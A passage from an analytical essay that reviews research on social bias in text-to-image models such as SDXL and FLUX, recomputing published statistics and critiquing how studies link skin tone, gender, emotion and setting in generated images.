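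Recomputing the anger result from the published scores gives a rank correlation of 0.49 and a p-value of about 0.0013. That is slightly weaker than the paper's figure, perhaps because rounding turned 13 of the 40 anger scores into zeros. A correlation of 0.49 is substantial, but it doesn't show that skin tone itself makes the difference. Ten portraits have the same Monk tone, 8, and their anger scores cover nearly the whole range:

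| Portrait at Monk tone 8 | Anger score (%) |
|---|---|
| Prisoner | 90.6 |
| Felon | 79.9 |
| Drug dealer | 67.4 |
| Gang member | 57.4 |
| Inmate | 56.9 |
| Immigrant | 36.7 |
| Refugee | 28.4 |
| Homeless person | 25.8 |
| Activist | 23.2 |
| Street vendor | 0.1 |

The five criminal roles take the top five places, with an average of 70 per cent, while the other five average 23 per cent. If role made no difference, chance would produce such a clean split once in 252 times. The averages for the five groups show the same thing:

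| Group | Roles | Mean Monk tone | Mean anger score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar | 17 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Blue-collar | 6 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Benevolent | 5 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Marginalised | 6 | 7.8 | 31.3 |
| Criminal | 6 | 8.2 | 61.1 |

Criminal and marginalised portraits differ by only a third of a step in skin tone, but the criminal ones score about twice as high on anger. Without the six criminal roles, the correlation between skin tone and anger falls to 0.25, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with 34 portraits.

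A fuller check compares portraits only with others in their own group. It subtracts each group's average ranks for tone and anger from its members' ranks, then correlates what remains. The correlation is −0.01, so practically all of the association that Ding and colleagues found comes from differences between groups. Because the sample is small, the true within-group correlation could be as large as about 0.3 in either direction, but a strong one is unlikely.

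Anger therefore seems to depend on role, as skin tone does. SDXL could have learned to associate "felon" with dark skin and, separately, with an angry face, without linking the two to each other, as with the ties and smiles of the hypothetical bankers and prisoners. The result is still an ugly stereotype and still supports the first premise, but it doesn't support the third, that the parts of a default depend on one another.

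The anger scores also vary between words that mean nearly the same thing. The prisoner scored 90.6 per cent and the convict 14.2, although the convict's portrait is a step darker. Gender and skin tone differed much less between the two words, with 95 per cent of the prisoners and 97 per cent of the convicts looking male, and average skin tones of 8.0 and 8.7. A default should hold when the wording changes slightly, so the evidence for SDXL's defaults for gender and skin tone is much stronger than the evidence for its default for anger.

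### Expressions that no picture has

The prisoner portrait's anger score of 90.6 per cent is the probability that a classifier assigned to the label "angry" for one blended face. It doesn't measure what share of the prisoners looked angry, or how angry the portrait looks. Such scores tend towards extremes. The farmer scored 100 per cent for sadness and the receptionist 100 per cent for happiness. Happiness, sadness and anger together account for less than 2 per cent of the street vendor's score, so the classifier must have put almost all its probability on labels that the published results leave out.

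If DeepFace also supplied the emotion scores, they come from a fairly crude model. According to *Deepface Emotion*, the chip maker NXP's documentation for an adapted version, the emotion model takes a grey image of 48 by 48 pixels and assigns it one of seven labels. It correctly labelled 56.5 per cent of the photographs in a standard test, which counts as a good score because the test is hard. Errors at that rate can average out over thousands of photographs, but each role in GLEaN has one portrait and one set of emotion scores.

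The blended face can also have an expression that appears in none of the original pictures. For example, one picture of a prisoner might show lowered brows and a tight mouth, another lowered brows and narrowed eyes, and a third a tight mouth and narrowed eyes. Each feature appears in two of the three pictures, so the median face would have all of them and look angrier than any of the originals. This happens because the median is calculated separately for each part of the face, regardless of which features occurred together. With a thousand pictures, the effect would be less tidy but have the same cause.

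Scoring the emotion in each picture separately would avoid this problem. It would also show whether the darker-skinned people looked angrier within a single group, such as the thousand or more pictures of activists. Ding and colleagues measured the skin tone of every picture but report emotion only for the composite portraits.

### When the classifier sees anger in dark skin

Emotion classifiers have shown racial bias in the direction that would produce this finding. In 2018 Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services. One of them, Face++, consistently rated Black players as angrier than White players, even when they smiled to the same degree, according to an incident record in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of what AI companies disclose.

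Khan and Stinson found something similar in two research models. They ran the models on a large set of photographs labelled for perceived race, then checked samples of the predictions by eye. Among the faces that the models had labelled with a negative emotion such as anger or sadness, 23 per cent of White faces, 33 per cent of Black faces and close to 38 per cent of Southeast Asian faces were smiling. Another 33 per cent of the White faces and 51 per cent of the Black faces had neutral expressions. One likely reason is that the training sets contain few dark-skinned people. Only 4 per cent of the images that Khan and Stinson sampled from two of these sets showed someone with one of the darkest skin tones.

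A classifier with this bias could score dark portraits as angrier even if SDXL gave everyone the same expression. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their tools may be biased, but a bias that depends only on skin tone can't explain why ten portraits with the same tone range from 0.1 to 90.6 per cent. It should also have produced a correlation within the groups, but there is no sign of one. Classifier bias may have inflated the association, but role better explains most of it.

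Wei and colleagues avoided emotion classifiers by naming the emotion in the prompt and recording the apparent race of the people generated. Across eight other models, asking for an angry person raised the share of Black-looking faces from 8 to 13 per cent, but asking for a happy person raised it more, to 19 per cent. These results don't fit a general link between dark skin and anger.

### Galton's convicts

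Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who coined the word "eugenics", invented blended portraits in the 1870s while looking for criminal types. In *Composite Portraits*, he described superimposing photographs of men convicted of murder, manslaughter and violent robbery, which he had obtained from the head of the prison service. The blended faces were better looking than the originals and lacked their "special villainous irregularities". In *Description of the Composites* (1883), he explained that the men looked villainous "in different ways" and that the differences disappeared in the blend.

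This result slightly favours GLEaN. If blending removes whatever varies from face to face, a prisoner's portrait that still looks angry probably reflects something that many of the prisoners share. The example of the three prisoners shows how that inference can fail, but only with a particular mix of expressions.

Another of Galton's results is more troubling for the method. He divided portraits of 56 women with the same disease into 20 with thin features and 36 with thickened ones, but the two composites still looked much alike because most of the faces were near the middle of the range. A composite can therefore hide a real difference. Ding and colleagues recognise that very different sets of pictures may produce similar portraits, and that a set with two distinct clusters becomes one face.

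Galton also noticed that blending enough faces, however varied, produces an "ideal expression". A clear and plausible composite is therefore no evidence that the people in it belong to a type. *Composites and Correlations*, an essay in the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, criticises how Galton sorted people into categories, such as criminals and successful families, before blending their portraits. He then took their resemblance as a sign of shared biology. The essay compares his categories to the words in a Stable Diffusion prompt.

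The comparison holds for GLEaN in that the researchers chose the labels. Ding, in *The Latent Gaze*, an online exhibit of the portraits, calls each one "a portrait of the label itself". But the pipeline would produce a face for any label that yields enough front-facing portraits, including "a person born on a Tuesday". Getting 40 distinct faces from 40 prompts shows that SDXL responds to the words, but it can't show that the model divides people into those 40 kinds or into the five groups.

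Galton used composite portraits to look for types of people, whereas Ding and colleagues use them to expose stereotypes. They warn that the portraits could reinforce those stereotypes if circulated without an explanation.

In *Mean Images* (2023), the artist Hito Steyerl describes the output of image generators as already composite, an average of captured pictures in the style of Galton. When she asked Stable Diffusion for a picture of herself, it made an unflattering, older-looking face, which she took as an approximation of how society sees her. She calls such pictures "mean images", playing on the senses of average, shabby and nasty.

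As a technical description, this fits GLEaN's portraits better than it fits the pictures used to make them. Each SDXL picture is a separate sample, not an average of photographs. Women make up 43 per cent of the activists SDXL generates, and they disappear from the portrait only because the pictures are blended. A viewer who takes the portrait for what SDXL "imagines", as Ding and colleagues put it, may wrongly conclude that the model has a single fixed idea of an activist.

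### The missing background

Ding and colleagues say that bias spans appearance, setting, social identity and emotional perception, but their study measures only some of these. Gender and skin tone cover part of appearance. The emotion scores cover emotional perception, with the problems described above. Social identity is the prompt, which the researchers supplied.

The researchers' evidence about the training data is one search for "nurse" in LAION-2B, with filters similar to those used to prepare SDXL's data. They report dolls, a firefighter and sexualised costumes among the results but give no counts, so the search can't show how common such images are among photographs of nurses. The examples also don't match what the model produced. The nurse's portrait is a woman with a happiness score of 95.7 per cent, and none of the researchers' measurements would detect a doll or a costume.

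Ding and colleagues didn't measure setting. Aligning the pictures by the eyes keeps the faces in place but shifts everything behind them, so a thousand different rooms blend into a blur. They say that the focus on faces can erase biases in setting, objects and body position. Evidence that SDXL or any other model ties certain people to certain places has to come from studies that describe the whole picture.

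## Recurring combinations of people, places and activities

The second premise is that a model's defaults are combinations of people, places and activities. Most of the evidence for it comes from De Rosa Palmini and colleagues, who studied how image generators depict human values such as success, care and freedom. An image generator has to depict success in a single scene, while a chatbot can describe several kinds of success in one answer.

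The values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory groups 56 of them into ten domains, including Achievement, Hedonism and Benevolence. The researchers added closely related values, such as "generous", to reach 70, and wrote a positive and a negative prompt for each ("a successful person" and "an unsuccessful person"). Four models each made 50 images for each of the 140 prompts, 28,000 in all. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image have open weights, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image is proprietary.

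### From images to prototypes

A vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, answered five questions about every image, covering the age and gender of the people, what they wore or carried, the other objects, the place, and what the people were doing. It was instructed to list only what was visible and to use the most specific word for the place, such as "office" instead of "indoors".

A second program joined the five answers into one description and turned it into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions got similar lists. The researchers then grouped the lists with K-means clustering, which starts with K centre points, assigns each description to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. They clustered images from all the models and prompts together, so one group could contain FLUX.2's pictures of success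 and Gemini's pictures of ambition.

Finally, a language model gave each group a detailed label, such as "adult man in a suit sitting at a desk in an office", and a broader one, such as "office work", using the words that appeared most often in the group's descriptions. The detailed labels define 121 visual prototypes, and the broader ones define 56 situations. A man and a woman doing the same office job would belong to two prototypes but one situation.

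To compare prototypes across values, the researchers also sorted them on four axes:

| Axis | Categories |
|---|---|
| Setting | Institutional (offices, schools), vernacular (streets, cafés, parks), domestic, natural |
| Sociality | One person, two people, a group |
| Mode of engagement | Posing, thinking or communicating, resting or consuming, practical action |
| Social register | Formal, affluent, occupational or service, everyday, recreational, hardship |

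Three text encoders each matched every prototype to the category with the most similar definition, and the prototype was assigned the category that most encoders matched it to. The encoders agreed on at least 90 per cent of the prototypes on every axis. But this step categorises whole prototypes, so every image in a prototype gets the same four categories. For example, a picture of two people counts as solitary if its prototype is mostly solitary.

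### Measuring how narrow the output is

A simple count of prototypes would give a rare scene as much weight as a common one. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues therefore use the inverse Simpson index, a measure of diversity, which they call breadth:

N_eff = 1 / Σ π_c²

where π_c is the share of a model's images for one prompt that fall into prototype c. If 50 images split evenly between two prototypes, N_eff is 1 / (0.5² + 0.5²) = 2. If 45 fall into one and 5 into the other, it is 1 / (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.22, because the second prototype hardly adds any variety. The lowest possible value is 1, when all the images share a prototype, and the highest is 50.

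For the positive prompts, the average breadth was 4.69 prototypes and 3.50 situations, so some of the variety comes from putting different people into the same situation. The negative prompts gave slightly broader results, at 5.37 prototypes and 3.86 situations. Stable Diffusion 3.5 averaged 7.64 prototypes for the positive prompts, while the other three models averaged between 3.30 and 4.14. Achievement was the narrowest domain, with 2.34 situations, and Benevolence the broadest, with 4.65.

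The suited man at an office desk accounts for 62.8 per cent of the images for "a successful person", but his share differs widely between models. He appears in about 92 of the 100 images from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, and in only about a third of those from Gemini and Stable Diffusion 3.5. These figures are inferred from the pooled share and the models' breadth scores. FLUX.2 has a breadth of 1.00, so all 50 of its images fell into one prototype. Qwen-Image has a breadth of 1.37, which a split of 42 to 8 would give. The pooled share can reach 62.8 per cent only if the suited man is the main prototype in both.

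He was also the most common result for "a law-abiding person", "an obedient person" and "a healthy person". Since such different words lead to the same man, clothes and room, the combination may be what these models tend to produce for a respectable adult in general, rather than a response to any one of those words.

Images of pleasure usually showed a woman. The three largest prototypes were women in swimwear on a beach (27.7 per cent), women lounging in a silk robe with wine (15.8 per cent) and women drinking a cocktail by the beach (14.3 per cent). The researchers conclude that the models depict hedonism as affluent consumption, and they put 57.8 per cent of the pleasure images in the affluent register. That is exactly the total for these three prototypes, so they apparently classified women in swimwear on a beach as affluent, although "swimsuit" is one of their own keywords for the recreational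 register. Without that prototype, the affluent share would be 30.1 per cent, so the finding of affluence depends partly on the classification, although the prevalence of women and beaches is a firm finding.

Only 1.7 per cent of the images for positive values had an occupational or service theme, and most of those showed men painting at an easel or soldiers with rifles. Nurses and social workers would have suited Benevolence, and chefs or engineers would have suited Achievement. Adults made up 91.4 per cent of the people, and children almost never represented a value on their own. The negative prompts raised the share of men from 60.6 to 84.8 per cent. Some images exaggerated ordinary failure by showing unsuccessful people among ruins or in tattered clothes.

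### A comparison with people's answers

To judge whether 3.50 situations is few, De Rosa Palmini and colleagues used an earlier survey of 227 people in the UK and 214 in India. Participants had listed typical situations in which a given value mattered to them, who was there and what they did. The survey covered 21 of the same values. The researchers clustered the answers the same way as the image descriptions and repeatedly drew samples of 50 to match the 50 images per prompt.

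The human answers had an average breadth of 15.20 situations, against 3.46 for the models. The models' average fell below the human range for all 21 values. For success, 11.9 per cent of the human answers were about athletic training, 8.0 per cent about exams and 5.3 per cent about career advancement, whereas 70.2 per cent of the images showed office work. For daring, mountain hiking appeared in 75 per cent of the images and 9 per cent of the human answers.

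However, the two tasks were quite different. Each participant listed between two and seven situations per value, and someone who has already written "getting promoted" is unlikely to write it again. The models generated each image separately from the same prompt, so earlier images did not make repetition less likely. Participants also described when a value matters, which is different from describing what a successful person looks like. A closer comparison would ask several hundred people to describe one picture each, and many of them might well describe someone in a suit.

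The researchers call the comparison an approximation, so the size of the gap is only a rough estimate. But the results help rule out the possibility that the models can only draw a few kinds of scene. Across the 21 values, their images covered 45 kinds of situation, nearly as many as the 52 in the human answers, though the images for any one value showed few of them. When the researchers steered the models towards the missing situations, the scenes for a given value became far more varied.

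### Solitary figures and pairs

In 89.0 per cent of the images for positive values, the prototype was a solitary figure. Even for Benevolence, which concerns the welfare of other people, the share was 62.8 per cent. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues describe the models' defaults as individualistic, but nearly all the prompts asked for "a person", and an image of one person fits that request.

They checked this with two other templates, "a group of successful people" and "an image representing success". The wording mostly affected sociality. Only 3 of the 14 comparisons on the other three axes (setting, activity and register) changed significantly, so these depend little on the template. "An image representing success" is the better test of individualism because it does not mention a person. It reduced the share of solitary figures from 90.4 to 78.4 per cent, but groups increased only from 6.7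 to 7.7 per cent, so the original wording explains some of the solitude but not most of it.

Images of one person can't show how a model arranges people in relation to each other. *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (Wan and Chang, 2024) examined 216 pictures from DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI model, each showing two people in roles of unequal power. According to *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), the more powerful role went to the man. Wan and Chang also wanted to test Stable Diffusion, but it failed to draw both people in most attempts.

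More recent models can handle such scenes. *EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on six kinds of emergency: a drowning, a fall on a subway platform, a fall in the street, an apartment fire, a car accident and a flood. A typical prompt asked for a "nearby person" reacting to someone struggling in a river, without stating that the nearby person helps. The researchers collected 4,200 emergency images and 1,050 of matching everyday scenes. Three vision-language models labelled the person in danger and the nearest bystander in each picture, again by majority vote. On a sample of 400 images, their behaviour labels matched those of human annotators 88 per cent of the time.

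When the prompt did not specify anyone's sex, 85.7 per cent of the people in danger were men, as were 69.0 per cent of the nearest bystanders. Older people made up 7.9 per cent of those in danger and 3.4 per cent of the bystanders. Averaged over the two roles, the share of men was 27 percentage points from an even split in the emergencies, compared with 15 points in the matching everyday scenes.

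Women were about twice as common among the bystanders as among the people in danger, in images made from the same prompts. This result links sex to a role in the scene, not only to a job title. However, the prompts describe the two people in different words, so the model may draw a man for "someone" in the water and, less reliably, for a "nearby person", without representing how the two people relate.

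To compare who helps, Tang and colleagues added prompts that specified the bystander's sex, age or region, then grouped the bystanders by how they looked in the pictures. Men visibly helped, for example by reaching out or making a phone call, in 61.5 per cent of cases, and women in 55.6 per cent. Dark-skinned bystanders helped slightly more often than light-skinned ones (66.9 against 62.8 per cent), which doesn't fit a general link between dark skin and bad roles. The average gap of six points between men and women is a poor guide to any one model, because the models differed a lot. In GPT-Image-1.5, the sex that helped more often did so 1.08 times as often as the other, while in Seedream 5 the ratio was about 2.6.

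### Gender across activities, places and objects

In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) put one element of a scene into each prompt and measured the apparent gender of the person who appeared with it. Their 3,217 prompts, such as "a person who is mowing the lawn" and "a person and a pillow", covered 1,405 everyday activities, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations.

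The researchers generated 200 images for each prompt with each of five open models, two from the FLUX.1 family and three versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5. They divided the images among five wordings of the prompt, replacing "a person" with "a friend" or "a colleague", for example. A detection program cut the people out of each image, and a vision-language model then judged the gender of each cut-out, so that it couldn't label someone a woman because the image showed a kitchen. Its judgements matched human labels on 228 of 229 test images.

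The table gives the average share of images showing women for some groups of similar prompts:

| Prompts about | More women | More men |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Baby care 88%, crafts 85%, shopping 83% | Football 2%, mowing 3%, car maintenance 8% |
| Places | Schools 68%, childcare 60% | Car-related places 7%, industrial sites 9% |
| Objects | Jewellery 77%, textiles 62% | Metal objects 21%, vehicles 26% |
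| Occupations | Nursing 96%, veterinary work 90% | Construction 1%, vehicle-related jobs 1% |

The same division appears in all four kinds of prompt, which cover activities, places, objects and jobs. The models associate women with care, clothing and children, and men with machines, vehicles and physical work. Unrelated habits could produce this division in one kind of prompt, but they are less likely to produce it in all four. The five models also ranked the prompts in much the same order. These results are the best evidence that associations between people and the rest of the scene are systematic, and they come from far more prompts than the study of values used.

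Men outnumbered women in most of the images, and this general imbalance can hide or override a stereotype. People tend to associate the flute and violin with women, and these instruments had the highest share of women in the images. But across all the instrument prompts, women appeared in only 27 per cent of the pictures. Women were the majority in images of laundry (68 per cent) and washing dishes (66 per cent), though a much smaller majority than in images of nursing.

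Girrbach and colleagues tested links between gender and one other element at a time. They didn't measure whether the women shown in schools also wore certain clothes or did certain things there. They also removed every image that showed both a man and a woman, because such an image has no single gender to record, so the study can't show who teaches whom in the classroom. The prompts supplied the activity or place, so all of these results are associations across prompts. A model could produce them by separately linking "mowing" to men and "baby care" to women.

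### Clusters in data without natural groups

K-means returns as many groups as the researcher asks for, even if the data points are spread uniformly. Getting 121 prototypes is therefore no evidence that the images fall into 121 natural types.

De Rosa Palmini and colleagues tried values of K from 10 to 200 in steps of ten and gave each a silhouette score, which is high when descriptions are much closer to their own group than to the next one. They chose the largest K that scored within 5 per cent of the best, to preserve details such as the sex of the person. (The total of 121 isn't a multiple of ten, perhaps because some groups received the same label.) With a smaller K, a man and a woman in similar offices might have shared a prototype, and the average breadth would have been lower than 4.69, so that figure can only be interpreted together with the choice of K.

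The objection is weaker against the finding that the output is narrow, because images can be concentrated in a few prototypes even if the prototypes are arbitrary. If all 121 were equally common and prompts made no difference, 50 images would have a breadth of about 36. Some prototypes are much more common than others, so the real baseline is lower, but it would have to be far lower to explain an average below five. The objection also doesn't undermine the differences between models or between values, because the same 121 prototypes apply to all of them.

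The labels are more vulnerable because the language model wrote them from separate counts of clothes, objects and other features, not from a count of how often the features occurred together. In an example from the researchers' instructions to the model, a group's descriptions mention 1,233 suits, 730 desks and 376 laptops, and the label is "adult man in a suit sitting at a desk in an office". If those are real counts, at least 40 per cent of the suited people in the group have no desk in their descriptions. The label resembles one of Ding and colleagues' composite portraits, because it combines the most common features into a scene that only some of the images show in full.

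### Descriptions written by another model

Qwen2-VL, which wrote the descriptions, also learned from captioned pictures and may have learned the same associations as the image generators. If it wrote "office" whenever a picture showed a suit against a blurred background, the descriptions would link suits with offices more strongly than the pictures do.

The researchers repeated the analysis with two other description models, InternVL2 and LLaVA-1.6. The new breadth scores ranked the combinations of model and value in almost the same order, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.90 at the level of prototypes. Stable Diffusion 3.5 was still the broadest model and Achievement the narrowest domain. Replacing the language model that wrote the labels also made little difference. These checks show that the results don't depend on one particular program, but all three description models could have learned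 the same association from similar data.

The researchers' manual check of 100 descriptions is more useful here, because they compared the descriptions with the pictures. They found no wrong answers. With a sample of that size, up to about 3 per cent of images could still have invented details, but that is too few to explain the suited man's 62.8 per cent. Omissions are a more realistic problem. Answers about objects were too general in 15 per cent of cases, and answers about the place in 13 per cent. If Qwen2-VL tends to skip unexpected objects, the scenes will seem more alike than they are.

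Other researchers have found ways to reduce the problem. Girrbach and colleagues cut people out of their surroundings before judging gender, while Chakraborty and colleagues told their description model not to mention gender and used separate detectors to check objects and posture. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used CLIP to compare images numerically, without written descriptions. It found that SDXL and DALL-E 3 images of "a person with a disability" were closer to images of people with a mobility impairment than to images of blind or deaf people. This suggests that the models have a narrow default image of disability, which a describer could not have introduced. However, CLIP also responds to lighting and background and has learned associations of its own.

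### Whether the parts depend on one another

A low breadth, like any common combination, doesn't show that the parts are linked. For independent attributes, the breadth of the combinations is simply the product of the separate breadths:

N_eff(a, b) = N_eff(a) × N_eff(b)

If a hypothetical model draws men 90 per cent of the time and, independently, offices 90 per cent of the time, gender and setting each have a breadth of 1.22. Their joint breadth is 1.22 × 1.22 ≈ 1.49, which is very narrow even though the two are not linked. In the earlier example, where every man is in an office and every woman is elsewhere, gender and setting each have a breadth of 2, but their joint breadth is also only 2, half the 4 that independence would give.

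De Rosa Palmini and colleagues report how varied whole scenes are, but not whether the elements of a scene depend on each other within a prompt. Their figures for "success" allow a rough test. Men appeared in 81.2 per cent of the images and office work in 70.2 per cent. If the two were independent, men doing office work would appear in about 57 per cent (0.812 × 0.702). Images of a suited man at a desk make up 62.8 per cent on their own, so men and office work occur together more often than chance predicts.

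Pooling the four models could have created this association, just as pooling bankers and prisoners linked ties with smiles. FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image each have a situational breadth of 1.00, meaning all their successful people are doing office work, so we can't tell from their images whether the situation depends on sex. Removing them leaves 100 images from Gemini and Stable Diffusion 3.5. About 40 of these show office work, and between 62 and 70 show men. If sex and situation were unrelated, we would expect 25 to 28 images of men doing office work, but there are about 34.

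The remaining excess suggests some dependence between sex and place, but it too could come from a difference between the two models, if one draws both more men and more offices than the other. With enough images, a separate table of sex against place for each model would show whether the dependence is real for "success". For FLUX.2, this would also require a prompt that doesn't produce the same scene every time.

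## Whether changing one attribute changes the others

If a prompt for a successful person always gives a man at a desk, its images can't show whether the desk depends on the person being a man. A researcher can test this by also asking for a successful woman. If successful women appear at desks as often as successful men, the desk doesn't depend on the person's sex.

Counterfactual prompts of this kind also avoid the main weakness of comparisons across roles, where the role itself can cause both attributes. "A male banker" and "a female banker" differ in only one word, so if the women smile more, the role can't be the reason. A hidden third factor can't be either, because the researcher chooses the word, much as doctors in a trial assign the treatment.

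### Eight attributes of 26 occupations

Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, used a tool called BiasConnect to test whether correcting one bias in a model makes another better or worse. They took 26 occupations and edited the prompt for each along eight dimensions: gender, age, ethnicity, body type, disability, environment, clothing and emotion. For example, they edited "A photo of a librarian" to specify that the librarian was "in formal attire" or "in informal attire", or "working indoors" or "working outdoors".

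Five open models each made 48 pictures for every original and edited prompt, or 33,696 pictures per model. A vision-language model, MiniGPT-v2, answered multiple-choice questions about each picture. Stable Diffusion 2.1 also made pictures for a second, more varied set of 100 prompts, for which a language model had chosen the dimensions and written the edits.

Their measure, Intersectional Sensitivity, gives the effect of equalising one attribute, x, on another, y:

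IS_xy = w(y, original prompt) − w(y, x equalised)

Here w is the Wasserstein distance between the observed distribution of y and a target distribution, which in most of the experiments is an even split. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. It is scaled so that 0 means no bias and 1 means complete bias. For an attribute with two values and an even target, w is |2p − 1|, where p is the share of either value. To equalise gender, for example, the researchers pool 48 pictures of female librarians with 48 of male ones. A positive score means that equalising x brings y closer to the target, and a negative score means that it moves y further away.

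Equalising librarians' clothing in Stable Diffusion 3.5 made their expressions more varied than in the original pictures, with a score of 0.31 for emotion. Librarians in formal clothes looked serious, and those in informal clothes looked happy. The prompts specified the clothes but not the mood, so changing the clothes changed the mood while the job stayed the same.

For athletes, equalising ethnicity scored −0.40 for gender, which means that the majority sex's share moved 20 percentage points further from half, for example from 60 to 80 per cent. Shukla and colleagues cite South Asian athletes, who were mostly men in the pictures. But South Asians were one of six ethnic groups in the mixture, so they could have moved the overall share by about 8 points at most. Some of the other groups must also have become more male, perhaps because any mention of ethnicity changes the kind of picture the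 model produces. The score doesn't distinguish such a general effect from a difference between the groups.

### Side effects of correcting a bias

Shukla and colleagues measured how often correcting one bias in Stable Diffusion 1.4 worsens another. They corrected each bias separately using ITI-GEN, an existing method that learns additions to the prompt from reference pictures. In 29.4 per cent of cases, the correction made the split of another attribute less even.

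This is weaker evidence of dependence than it seems. The figure includes every negative score, however small, and with 48 pictures per prompt the scores vary by chance. Even if correcting one attribute had no effect on another, the second could move slightly further from the target up to half the time.

The scores from the edited prompts also predicted the scores from ITI-GEN, with an average correlation of 0.65 across occupations and 0.91 for musicians. But some of this correlation comes from how the scores are calculated, because both subtract a later distance from the same starting distance. If the three distances were unrelated but equally variable, the scores would still correlate at 0.5. The rest of the agreement suggests that some of the links also appear when a different method changes the attribute.

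Shukla and colleagues then built InterMit, a correction method that uses these scores. The user chooses which attributes to correct, a target for each, and weights that add up to 1. InterMit calculates the weighted average bias and stops if it is below 0.35. Otherwise it uses the weighted Intersectional Sensitivity scores to pick the attribute whose correction should help most, adds edits for that attribute to the prompt, and repeats.

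On Stable Diffusion 1.4, InterMit made an average of 2.38 corrections when users wanted to correct an average of 3.15 attributes. The average remaining bias was 0.33, compared with 0.52 for ITI-GEN. In one example, the user gave age and ethnicity equal weight, and correcting ethnicity alone was enough. Links between attributes could explain why InterMit needed fewer corrections, but its stopping rule could too, because when two attributes have equal weight, InterMit can stop after fully correcting one, even if the other still has a bias of almost 0.70.

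### A strong link that scores zero

Intersectional Sensitivity can also be 0 when two attributes are strongly linked. Suppose a model draws equal numbers of women and men for "a photo of a librarian", and 90 per cent of the women smile but only 10 per cent of the men do. Half of all the librarians smile. Equalising gender changes nothing because the numbers were already equal, so both distances are 0 and the score is 0. If the model drew women 90 per cent of the time by default, 82 per cent of the original librarians would smile, and the same link would score 0.64.

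The opposite error is also possible. Suppose 10 per cent of librarians smile by default, but half of them smile when the prompt mentions clothes of any kind. Clothing then scores 0.8 for smiling, even though formal and informal clothes have the same effect.

The score also depends on the target distribution. In one experiment, Shukla and colleagues replaced the even split with the distribution in 48 Google Images pictures of computer programmers, most of whom wore informal clothes. For Kandinsky 2.2, the effect of varying clothing on clothing itself fell from +0.88 to −0.79, although the model was the same. This dependence makes sense for a measure of whether a correction helps, but it means the score doesn't describe how the model links its attributes.

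Mutual information measures dependence directly and needs no target:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) · log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))]

For every combination of values, the sum compares how often the combination occurs with how often it would occur if the attributes were independent, so it is 0 exactly when they are isolated. In the smile example, with equal numbers of women and men, it is 0.53 bits out of a possible 1, so knowing a librarian's sex removes about half of the uncertainty about the smile. In the example where any mention of clothes has the same effect, the mutual information between the type of clothes and smiling is 0. Mutual information doesn't show which sex smiles more, so researchers would have to publish the underlying table as well.

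An earlier version of the study, *Bias Connect* (Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025), tested dependence directly. For each pair of attributes, it used a table with a row for each edited prompt and a column for each value of the other attribute, applied a chi-square test, and kept the link only if the p-value was below 0.0001. This threshold is strict, though the smile example would pass easily. With 48 pictures per prompt and two values per attribute, the shares must differ by at least about 40 percentage points, for example 70 per cent against 30.

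Eight dimensions allow 56 links between different attributes for each occupation. At this threshold, chance would produce a false link in fewer than one occupation in a hundred. The number of links in Stable Diffusion 1.4 ranges from 5 for nurses to 14 for librarians across the seven occupations the researchers list. These counts are better evidence for the third premise than the Intersectional Sensitivity scores are.

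Some of the links may be trivial. For example, people who work outdoors tend to dress less formally. Others could come from MiniGPT-v2's labelling. If it tended to describe people in suits as serious, that would create a link between suits and seriousness, though random mistakes would mostly hide links.

One edit can also change several attributes at once. The doctoral thesis *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) compares pictures for "an old man at a church" and "an Asian old man at a church". The first prompt produced grim, seated white men, while the second produced smiling, standing men in brighter scenes. The thesis also shows chefs "in Africa" outdoors among trees, while chefs elsewhere tend to be indoors. These are selected examples without counts, so they illustrate such links but can't show how common they are.

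### Emotion words change who appears

Wei and colleagues, who found that emotion prompts changed the racial mix of the faces, also recorded the faces' sex and age. They used the prompt "A photorealistic portrait of a [emotion] person, front-facing", and left the emotion out for a neutral comparison. Each of eight models made 1,000 faces for each version of the prompt. The prompts don't mention a role, unlike those for Ding and colleagues' composite portraits, where anger varied with the role.

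| Emotion in the prompt | Men (%) | Aged 40 or over (%) | White (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 8.1 | 49.0 |
| Happy | 57.7 | 5.9 | 42.7 |
| Sad | 73.9 | 20.9 | 72.7 |
| Fearful | 73.3 | 23.5 | 81.8 |
| Surprised | 79.5 | 0.4 | 83.9 |
| Disgusted | 90.8 | 43.3 | 81.4 |
| Angry | 95.4 | 59.4 | 63.1 |

One word in a prompt can change the sex, age and apparent race of the people in the pictures, even though the prompt mentions none of these. Wei and colleagues call this a "social grammar", a learned system that ties emotions to certain kinds of people.

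The effects are too large to be explained by errors in the face classifier. When the prompt specified a person's sex as well as the emotion, the classifier identified the sex correctly at least 97 per cent of the time for every emotion, so it wasn't mistaking large numbers of angry women for men.

The result doesn't depend on the word "sad" either. "Unhappy" gave nearly the same mix of sexes and races. Like "sad", it made the faces older, though in some models by a noticeably different amount. Wei and colleagues also tested Chinese prompts, but only the neutral version, so they didn't check whether emotion words have the same effect in Chinese.

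Some of the effect could be visual rather than social. Psychologists have found that angry expressions share physical features with mature, dominant-looking faces, so drawing an angry expression might also make a face look older and more masculine. But the same research associates fear with babyish features, so this would not explain why the fearful faces were also older and more often male than the neutral ones.

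### Gender words change the objects in the scene

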